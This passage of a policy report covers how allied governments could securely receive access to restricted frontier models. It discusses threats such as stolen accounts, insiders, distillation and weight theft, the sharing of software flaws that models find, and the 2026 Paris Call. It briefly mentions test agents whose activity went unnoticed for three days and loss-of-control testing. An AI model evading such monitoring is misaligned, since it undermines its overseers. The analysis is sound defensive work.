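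Britain's long cooperation with the United States may still have helped Narayan. He was asking Washington to restore an arrangement that had already worked, for an institute whose findings American developers had used. The EU, which had no such history of testing American models, is not publicly known to have received a similar assurance. But AISI's technical skill could explain this difference as easily as Britain's intelligence ties, and political differences could outweigh both. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global AI standards and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

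## What security would a government have to show before receiving access?

The United States has published no rule on what security an ally needs before its agencies can use a restricted model. In spring 2026 it had not settled the question for its own departments either. According to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told them on 14 April that he wanted safeguards in place before they might get a modified version of Mythos Preview. Eight weeks later, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agencies' technology leaders still lacked clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks.

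An ally preparing a request for access has to guess what security conditions it must meet. It can look at what developers already ask of customers, at studies of how to protect model weights, and at the treaties under which governments protect each other's secrets.

### How a recipient could lose control

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that Google supported, comes closest to providing a ready-made threat list. It was written for private firms that test models and leaves out governments, but a ministry faces most of the same threats.

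The most ordinary threat is a stolen account. In August 2025 thieves took login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data. A token keeps software logged in, so whoever holds one needs no password. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys, OpenAI required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to sign in with a passkey stored in hardware, such as a physical key that plugs into a laptop, from 1 September 2026 or go back to the default model. A fake login page cannot collect a passkey that never leaves the device, but the passkey does not help if an intruder steals a token after the user has signed in. For that reason, a careful supplier would also want sessions to expire quickly and to work only on approved computers. OpenAI has let organisations vouch for their own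 login systems, but a supplier of Mythos-class models might prefer to inspect a ministry's system itself.

People with legitimate access are harder to guard against. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It reportedly used the model continuously, though not for attacks. A government that vets its staff but not its contractors would be vulnerable to the same kind of breach.

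A recipient may also use the model for something it never agreed to. Suppose a national agency is given access to Mythos 5 to check hospital software, and a colleague in the intelligence service asks the agency to look for a way into a foreign ministry that runs the same software. The prompts for both tasks would look almost identical, so the developer might not notice. Only someone who can compare the logs with the agency's work could catch this, which is an argument for outside audits.

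Someone with hosted access can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues point out that distillation can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which some evaluators need for their work. A government with a national AI company to support would be somewhat tempted to distill a model it had access to.

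If a developer shares the weights themselves, one careless recipient is enough for it to lose control of the model. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved outside researchers in February 2023, but the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not retrieve the copies.

The results of using a model can leak too, including reports of unpatched flaws. The table lists the controls for each threat.

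| Threat | Access most exposed | Main controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | Hosted access, especially with relaxed safeguards | Hardware keys, approved computers, short sessions, alerts on unusual use | An intruder takes over an approved computer |
| Insider | Every form | Vetted users, small teams, two people for sensitive steps, logs that users cannot alter | A vetted employee photographs a screen |
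| Use beyond the agreed purpose | Relaxed hosted access and installed copies | Written use limits, logging, outside audits | The supplier never sees the logs of an installed copy |
| Copying through answers | Hosted access and pre-release testing | Caps on requests, detection of systematic questioning | Someone spreads the questions over many accounts |
| Theft of weights | Installed copies and transferred weights | Isolated networks, encryption, guarded rooms, limits on outgoing data | A leading intelligence service makes it a priority |
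| Leak of results | Every form, including test reports | Restricted circulation, isolated storage | A reader repeats what they saw |

Logs help only if somebody reads them in time, and in July AISI took three days to notice what its test agents were doing. A supplier would therefore want live monitoring of any model with its safeguards off, and a duty to report a suspected breach within a fixed time, perhaps a day. With hosted access, early warning lets the developer close the account before a thief has done much with it. Access should also end on a set date, because Hurel and colleagues list forgotten accounts among the ways attackers get in.

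### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the fullest public study of weight theft. RAND, an American think tank, based it largely on interviews with 32 experts. The report covers 38 ways to steal weights or help a thief reach them, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

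The last column of this table is our judgement, based on what a recipient would hold and who would want to steal it. RAND did not assign levels to allied governments.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Access that would call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs | Summaries of test results |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside reviews | Ordinary hosted access |
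| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security | Hosted access with relaxed safeguards; pre-release testing |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers | A sealed copy on the recipient's machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, protection equal to Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers | Transferred weights of the strongest models |

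An ordinary customer holds no weights and mainly needs to protect its accounts and saved answers, so SL2 is about right. But SL2 does not protect against insiders, and one dishonest employee with access to Mythos 5 could ask it for working attack code. Pre-release testers have even more freedom, since CAISI says developers often give it models with the safeguards stripped back, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. CAISI's most detailed records of successful attacks would interest a foreign intelligence service, so they should have SL4 protection even where the rest of the test needs only SL3.

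A government that holds a copy of the model on its own machines also has to protect the weights. The host state is one of the difficulties. RAND warned that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a record of using state power against targets on their own soil. The French state controls the guards, the electricity and the law around any computer in a French ministry, so an American developer that put a sealed model there would have to trust the French government as well as the seal.

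Specialists disagree about the upper levels. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. If a supplier agrees with the second group, it will never send weights abroad, however much the ally spends on security.

### Standards and progress since 2024

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. A non-profit task force has since begun writing a standard for it. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), adapts the building rules for American intelligence facilities. It would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, bar anyone from entering the most sensitive areas alone, and use hardware to cap how fast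 data can leave. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so stealing them over a slow enough connection would take a very long time.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It does not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. An allied government has an advantage because it already runs a clearance system and owns secure buildings. It would still need suitable computers, and according to the draft, new security features in AI chips take years to develop.

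In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the idea of security levels to the know-how behind models. Some of that know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as can what a recipient learns by using a model. Isolated networks do little to prevent either kind of leak.

Written security commitments are easier to find than measurements of security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists protecting model weights as a common element. But the security standard Anthropic applied in 2025 was aimed at criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and states using broad, untargeted methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages in which Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against targeted theft by states.

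Public estimates of developers' security levels are informal. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful spies would keep the theft secret.

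If these estimates are right, a supplier that required SL4 of France would be asking for more security than most American developers have. It could defend the requirement because giving France a copy would add a new risk to the existing one. But it could not honestly call SL4 the industry norm, and requiring SL5 today would amount to refusing access.

### Security-of-information agreements

Governments can already share secrets under a legal arrangement called a security-of-information agreement, in which two states promise to protect each other's classified information to an agreed standard. They first match their classification levels, which may differ in number. France has used two since 2021, *Secret* and *Très Secret*, while the United States has three. Each side then gives the other's documents the protection it gives its own at the matching level. Only people with a security clearance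 and a need for the information may see it. Experts from one country can visit the other to check its buildings and procedures. The recipient promises to use the information only for the agreed purpose, to pass nothing to a third country or outside company without consent, and to report and investigate any loss. The United States signed such an agreement with the European Union in 2007.

These terms deal with several of the threats in the first table, especially insiders and leaked results. They would suit the classified tests that Trump ordered in June. The NSA could share its assessment of a covered frontier model with an ally much as it shares an intelligence report. The terms would also suit some work on classified networks. Reuters reported in the spring that the Pentagon had agreed with seven companies to run their models on those networks. If officers there gave a model secret material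 from an ally, the model's answers would need the same protection as the material.

Agreements between governments to protect classified information do not cover Fable 5. Under American rules, officials can normally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Anthropic developed Fable 5 privately and sells access to the public. Mythos 5 has far fewer users, but they too are bound by a company's terms rather than secrecy law. Anthropic is not a party to the agreements. If its staff read a French agency's unclassified requests, or a French official leaked one of the model's answers, neither government would have breached its agreement with the other. The agreements also do not require governments to share anything. Britain has exchanged secrets with the United States for decades, but the White House still asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

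A developer could write similar terms into a contract, including security clearances for users, inspections and a ban on passing results on. These terms make sense for a testing institute with a few dozen staff. But requiring every defender who uses Mythos 5 to hold a clearance would keep the model from many of the organisations it is meant to help. Clearances can take months, and a hospital's security team has no other reason to hold them.

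### What the recipient gives away

The agency receiving access also takes a risk, because a foreign company may end up with a record of the agency's weak points. This risk came up in ENISA's talks with Anthropic. Until the agency has fixed those weak points, a thief could use the record to break in, and the American government might also want it.

In June, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that "state data is our wealth and must remain protected". He also announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would end its contract with the American data company Palantir, Modern Ghana reports. A million civil servants are to get an AI assistant that runs on Mistral's models, partly to stop them using unapproved AI tools. Some officials had evidently been pasting their work into such tools, so a ban on foreign models would not by itself keep state data in France.

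A contract can require the developer to delete requests after a set period, not train on them, limit which employees can read them and report any breach, but it cannot exempt the developer from court orders. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American service providers must hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if they store it in Europe, and a court can forbid them to tell the customer. Early deletion is the best protection because deleted data can't be handed over. But the developer also needs those records to catch misuse, which is why Anthropic wanted to keep them for 30 days. The two governments would have to agree on how long the developer can keep them.

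Moving the service to a data centre in France offers limited protection if an American company still runs the computers, because American courts can still give that company orders. A sealed copy on the ministry's own machines protects the ministry's data but puts the supplier's model at risk.

Confidential computing is an attempt to get around this. The processor encrypts a job's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before sending anything, the other party requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the software it is running. If it works, a ministry could host weights it cannot read, or a developer could process requests it cannot read. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, though it was not yet ready for everyday use.

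This protection still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate main processor for some of it, and that commercial chip makers do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. A ministry that hosts the machine is well placed to attempt one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats this level of protection as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings and proposes special hardware for holding weights. If the developer cannot read requests, it also cannot check them for abuse. One compromise would be to run the misuse filter inside the protected area and send the developer only its alerts, but the ministry would have to accept that these reveal something about its requests.

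### How risk grows with each recipient

Each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, even if its security is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 recipients and 26% for 15. If better security halves each recipient's chance to 1%, the figure for 15 recipients falls to about 14%, so the supplier could admit three times as many partners for not much more risk than it had with 5.

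Project Glasswing had about 200 partners by June. If each partner has a 2% chance of a leak within a year, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one leak in that time. The 2% may be far too high, but the people running a programme of that size should expect an account to be stolen eventually and be ready to close it.

The weakest assumption is that recipients leak independently of one another. They often use the same login software or contractor, so one flaw can expose them all. If all 15 recipients either failed together or not at all, the chance of any leak in a given year would be only 2%, but all 15 would leak at once. The average number of leaks would still be 0.3 a year. If the recipients hold copies of the same weights, the calculation that assumes independence overstates the risk, because the first leak does nearly all the damage. But if they hold lists of their own unrepaired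 flaws, each leak does separate damage, and a year in which all 15 fail could be a disaster.

If 14 recipients each have a 1% chance of a leak and a fifteenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. Bringing the fifteenth up to the standard of the others cuts that to about 14%. An intelligence service would probably target the weakest recipient first, and a password stolen there may open an account at another. A supplier with a limited budget for helping allies should spend it on improving that recipient's security, or withhold access until the recipient improves.

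### Who would pass?

France had recently suffered a data breach when it asked for access. TechRadar reports that on 15 April 2026 ANTS, the agency responsible for French identity cards, passports and driving licences, detected an intrusion affecting its online portal. A seller on a criminal forum claimed to have 19 million records. The official count was 11.7 million accounts, according to VPN Central's *France Titres Confirms ANTS Data Breach Affecting 11.7 Million Accounts*. The exposed data could help criminals impersonate people.

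Another French case is closer to the stolen-account threat. In early 2024 hackers tricked their way into the accounts of advisers at Cap Emploi, a network that works with the state employment service, France Travail. They used those accounts to reach the records of everyone who had registered over the previous 20 years. In January 2026 the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced a €5 million fine against France Travail (*Data breach*, 2026). If outside advisers had been able to log in to a Mythos model as easily, the hackers would have had access to the model too.

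The American record is no better. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches. The NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools, and the WannaCry attackers used an exploit leaked from the NSA. The NSA leak, which happened even though the agency works under Top Secret rules, is the nearest precedent for a leak of attack code written by a model.

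Requiring a clean national record would therefore exclude everyone, including the supplier, and it would also be the wrong test. ANTS runs a public website for millions of people, so its breach is weak evidence of whether ANSSI could protect a room with twenty cleared analysts and no internet connection. Bodies like ANTS and France Travail probably have the most to gain from a model that finds flaws, but they would struggle to meet the conditions for using one. ANSSI could run the model for them and pass on only the fixes each one needs. An American inspector would then have a single team to check, and could ask who logs in, from which machines, and how quickly the team detected its last simulated break-in.

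## Who learns of the software flaws that a shared model finds?

If ANSSI used a model like Mythos 5 to check French hospitals' software, it would find flaws in products that hospitals in the United States and Japan also use. Once its analysts had confirmed a flaw, they would have to decide whom to tell and when. For cyber agencies, this is the most concrete part of what Macron asked for, because it concerns a specific flaw in a named product that someone has to fix before an attacker finds it.

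### From discovery to an installed patch

Someone has to check each flaw a model reports, because the flaw may not exist, it may do no harm, or another team may have already reported it. An analyst usually checks by reproducing the flaw, for example by sending the program the input that should make it fail. Organisations that have worked with Mythos and similar models now sort real flaws from false ones much better than they did at first, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

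The analyst then tells the software's maker. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only when a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, runs a programme for this. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* calls for the agency, the maker and the finder to aim to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions when they learn of the flaw. If a maker does not respond, CISA may publish after 45 days. Google's researchers normally give makers 90 days before publishing.

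Secrecy before public disclosure keeps a flaw from friendly governments as well as from attackers. An ally normally learns of the flaw when the public does, unless it found the flaw or makes the software.

Publishing the patch starts a race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Many attack before a patch is available. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. ENISA's survey of companies that manage other organisations' IT found that installing patches can take far longer.

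Project Glasswing has lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but that count does not show how many the makers had patched or how many users had installed the patches. If each repair took two days, which is a guess, 10,000 repairs would take one engineer about 90 years of work. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein.

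### When a government keeps a flaw secret

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to leave it unrepaired and use it to spy on a foreign government. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw notifies a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other members, which include the Treasury, the State Department and the CIA, and they have five working days to object. If they cannot agree, an interagency board decides. The members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. Each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret.

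Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has a similar process. It considers whether releasing a flaw would harm national security, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and what risk secrecy creates for "the UK and its allies", according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. It reviews each decision within twelve months. The American charter also has a heading for international partners, but under it officials consider how foreign relations would suffer if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out, rather than whether an ally's hospitals are open to attack. Australia and Canada have also published their processes.

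The WannaCry attack showed that a government can harm its allies by keeping a software flaw secret. The NSA had been using a flaw in Windows, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. In May, attackers used the agency's leaked exploit against computers whose owners had not installed the patch, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

Allies cannot easily tell how often an agency discloses the software flaws it finds. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, explained in The Cipher Brief's *Decoding Global Reactions to Trump's Victory* that naming the agency that found a flaw can draw attention to the flaw too soon, and that GCHQ does not insist on credit. A French ministry could therefore install a patch without knowing that GCHQ had found the flaw.

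Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only while others are unlikely to find it, and that becomes harder to assume as more companies and governments get models that search code quickly. A yearly review is slow in these conditions, particularly if openly released models gain this ability during 2027, as Peter Haigh expects.

An intelligence agency also has a reason to keep strong models away from allies. A German defender using Mythos 5 might find and report a flaw that the NSA was exploiting. Nothing on record shows that this influenced US decisions in 2026, but the motive would remain even if Germany improved its security.

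### The American clearinghouse

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. According to the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is to find and check flaws itself, coordinate participants' searches to avoid duplicate work, and set priorities for repairing flaws and distributing patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

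The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July. It was already collecting and checking flaws that day, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, and an official said it would use models such as Mythos to look for more. But its administrators were still building a way to pass on information about flaws without leaking it. In mid-August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to screen reports and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Qualifying reports become cases in VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA already used for coordinated disclosure.

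Gold Eagle is operating, but no foreign agency is publicly known to take part. The White House (2026) launch statement named the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as its government partners and referred to "American critical infrastructure companies" and open-source software partners. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials declined to identify the companies. Some foreigners must still learn of flaws early, because only the maker of a closed product can repair it, even if that maker is French, and many open-source programmers live outside the United States. But ANSSI would learn of a flaw in an American firewall only from a separate warning or the public announcement.

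American law also gives companies a reason not to share information with foreign governments. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with each other or with the US government, but its definition of eligible recipients excludes foreign governments, so an American bank would not be protected if it sent the same information to ANSSI. A White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed. Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026, though a House bill would renew it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

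Several experts doubted that the government needed Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies already did the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, saw "real value" in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, and that avoiding duplicate searches "only works on the people inside the tent". An allied agency outside the programme may spend weeks finding a flaw that Gold Eagle already has.

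Moussouris also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", who might otherwise have to break into more than a thousand projects and companies to collect the same information. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect this data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Intruders later breached another Treasury system. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) describes how members of Congress then questioned financial regulators about their own defences. No report connects the breach to Gold Eagle, but the breach gives allies a reason to ask about the Treasury's security before they send it anything.

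Allies might also ask what the NSA may do with their reports. The executive order does not forbid the agency from using a flaw for espionage before the software's maker has repaired it. An ally could instead report the flaw directly to the maker, or share it under an agreement that limits its use to defence. Under the American charter, agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the government does with a flaw.

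### What European law adds

The European Union has its own reporting system, which covers American companies that sell there. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty applies from 11 September 2026. A maker must send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

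Most flaws that a model finds would fall outside this duty, because it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. If ENISA's testers found an unexploited flaw with Mythos 5 and told the software's maker, the maker could fix it without filing a report. The duty would begin if attackers exploited the flaw before the patch was ready.

While the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that reporting unpatched flaws to governments within a day would create a tempting target for hackers and could help governments spy. Moussouris sees much the same danger in Gold Eagle. The final text partly addresses the concern about hackers by letting the national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries when it has good security reasons.

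Europe could also trade warnings drawn from these reports for early notice of the flaws Gold Eagle finds, which would benefit both sides. If attackers start exploiting an American firewall in Poland, European agencies should know within a day, and CISA would want to know just as quickly. The firewall's maker can tell CISA itself, but European agencies may see attacks on several makers' products at once and recognise them as one campaign. No agreement to exchange this information is publicly known.

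### Twenty days of warning

Suppose an American agency starts using a new model on day 0 and finds a flaw in a firewall that hospitals in many countries use.

| Day | What happens | Ally without a channel | Ally with a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The model finds the flaw | Does not know | Does not know |
| 5 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the maker | Does not know | Gets a warning and starts protecting itself |
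| 25 | The maker publishes a patch | Learns of the flaw along with attackers | Starts installing the patch with staff ready |
| 115 | Slow organisations finish installing it | Some systems have been open to attack for 90 days since publication | Fewer such systems, if the preparation worked |

The ally with a channel gains 20 days to act before the patch exists. It can take the firewall's management page off the internet, block the kind of traffic an exploit needs, and look for signs that someone has already broken in. If the warning leaks on day 5, an attacker gains the same 20 days, and organisations that got no warning have no defence prepared.

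Early warning prevents damage only if an attacker finds the flaw before day 25. Otherwise nobody attacks during those 20 days and the ally's precautions gain it little beyond a quicker installation. A leak, by contrast, can cause an attack that would never have happened. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently in time, and *p* the chance that the channel leaks it when no attacker has found it. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage outside the United States, 40 of them in countries on the channel, and that a warning halves the damage in those countries. The expected damage is then:

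- without a channel: 100 × *q*
- with a channel: 80 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*)

If *q* is 10%, the expected damage without a channel is 10 units. A channel with a 2% chance of leaking lowers this to 9.4, while one with a 5% chance raises it to 11.6. The expected damage is the same with or without a channel when the chance of a leak is about 2.8%. If better models raise *q* to 30%, a channel reduces expected damage as long as the chance of a leak is below about 10.7%. The spread of strong models therefore favours early sharing, even though it also makes each leaked flaw easier to exploit.

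Including another country in early warnings protects more systems but raises the chance of a leak. A large ally with well-run agencies is probably worth including. A country with few affected systems and poor security may add more risk than protection. It could get its warning a few days before the patch instead of on day 5.

The calculation leaves out damage in the United States, where the agency already knows of the flaw. Americans gain little directly from warning France, but if the warning leaked there, attackers could use the flaw against American hospitals. An American agency is therefore more reluctant to share than the calculation implies, unless France sends back equally useful warnings. The White House official who wanted to secure American systems before partners received new models also put this domestic interest first.

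Details of software flaws sometimes leak when they are shared before a patch is published. Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies such details early so that they can prepare their products. In 2012, after demonstration code for a Windows flaw appeared online, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025, after attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked again. It then stopped giving some Chinese companies demonstration code and sent them a general written description instead.

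### Warnings without the technical detail

Allied agencies could adopt a similar limit. On day 5, the American agency might tell ANSSI to block outside access to the firewall's management page until further notice, but not why. A hospital can follow that instruction without knowing what is wrong with the page. The agency would give the full details to the firewall's maker, and perhaps to a few allied analysts who need them to recognise an attack. Cyber agencies already use colour labels, called the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely a recipient may share a warning. Red restricts it to the people in the exchange, and amber allows limited circulation within the recipient's organisation and to its clients.

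Public guidance cannot replace these private warnings. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* refers readers to an "urgent call" that the Five Eyes issued over frontier AI threats. The Five Eyes cyber agencies also publish joint lists of the flaws that attackers exploit most. Attackers can read this guidance too, so agencies cannot use it to describe an unpatched flaw that only they and the software's maker know about.

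Leaving out the details of a flaw protects less than it once did, because an attacker who sees the instruction about the management page knows which part of the firewall to search, and a capable model can do much of the searching. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a case from June in which an attacker's AI agents took new techniques from published security research and tested malicious code against several security products. Until the patch is out, agencies would have to guard even a one-line instruction almost as carefully as the flaw itself, which is difficult once thousands of hospitals have received it.

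## What have governments agreed on joint testing and incident warnings?

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, technology executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration about testing frontier models and warning others when something goes wrong. It is the closest public match to the "platform" for common standards that Macron had announced in Evian. France and Canada were the only G7 governments to sign it.

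### Who signed, and who only attended

The Canadian prime minister's office published the signatories' names, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces. The French president's office listed the participants, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

| | First signatories | Took part but did not sign that day |
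|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United States (represented by its Treasury secretary) |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | None publicly known |
| Other organisations | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | The United Nations, the OECD |

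Macron wrote afterwards that "we secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That overstates the result, since four of the participating governments had not signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as a supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on assessing risks and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This may explain Japan's absence. Britain's absence is harder to explain, because Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise at the same meeting.

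BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. The Call remains open to others, but no later signatory is publicly known as of December 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also due to join a separate charter on children and AI that week. Under the charter, companies would accept some form of audit and certification before children use their models, according to an interview with Macron summarised in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The Paris Call does not include this advance approval.

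### The three commitments

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the official text from the French president's office, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to build on existing ones and include technical standards and testing tools that keep pace with the models. According to ABC Color, which has the fullest account, testers are to look for malicious uses, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for ways that people could lose control of a model. ABC Color also reports that the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

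A standard format would help a government without its own testers. At present, one laboratory may report how many steps of an attack a model completed, while another reports the share of tasks it solved, and a ministry in Oslo cannot easily compare the two. But the repository will hold only what testers consider safe to publish. ANSSI would most want to know how a model got into a network, and testers would probably withhold that. They could share it privately, perhaps under a security-of-information agreement, but only with governments that have one.

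Under the commitment on responsibilities, developers of advanced models promise to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. For example, if an American model wrecked a Norwegian hospital's network, the hospital would want to know whether it could claim against the developer or only against the firm that deployed the model.

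The Call's signatories promise better early warnings and reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

### No access, dates or penalties

The Call's opening sentence expresses a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but none of its three commitments creates a right to use a model or to test one before its release. The commitment on independent evaluation comes closest, but a developer could meet it by inviting a security company in San Francisco to test the model, without giving any foreign government access.

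The declaration is not binding, and the French communiqué includes neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but it would never work without regulators to follow up. He is right that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI or France keeps its promises. Voluntary arrangements can still last when both sides benefit, as AISI's agreements with developers have for more than two years. Companies may benefit here too, because governments promise legal frameworks that give them more certainty.

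The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, which is true only in the sense that companies and governments signed the same text in Paris. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments announced a separate agreement from the companies' promises. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised there to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. More of the leading developers joined the Seoul promises than the Paris Call, and the published accounts of the Call mention no comparable promise to hold back a dangerous model.

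### The network of testing institutes

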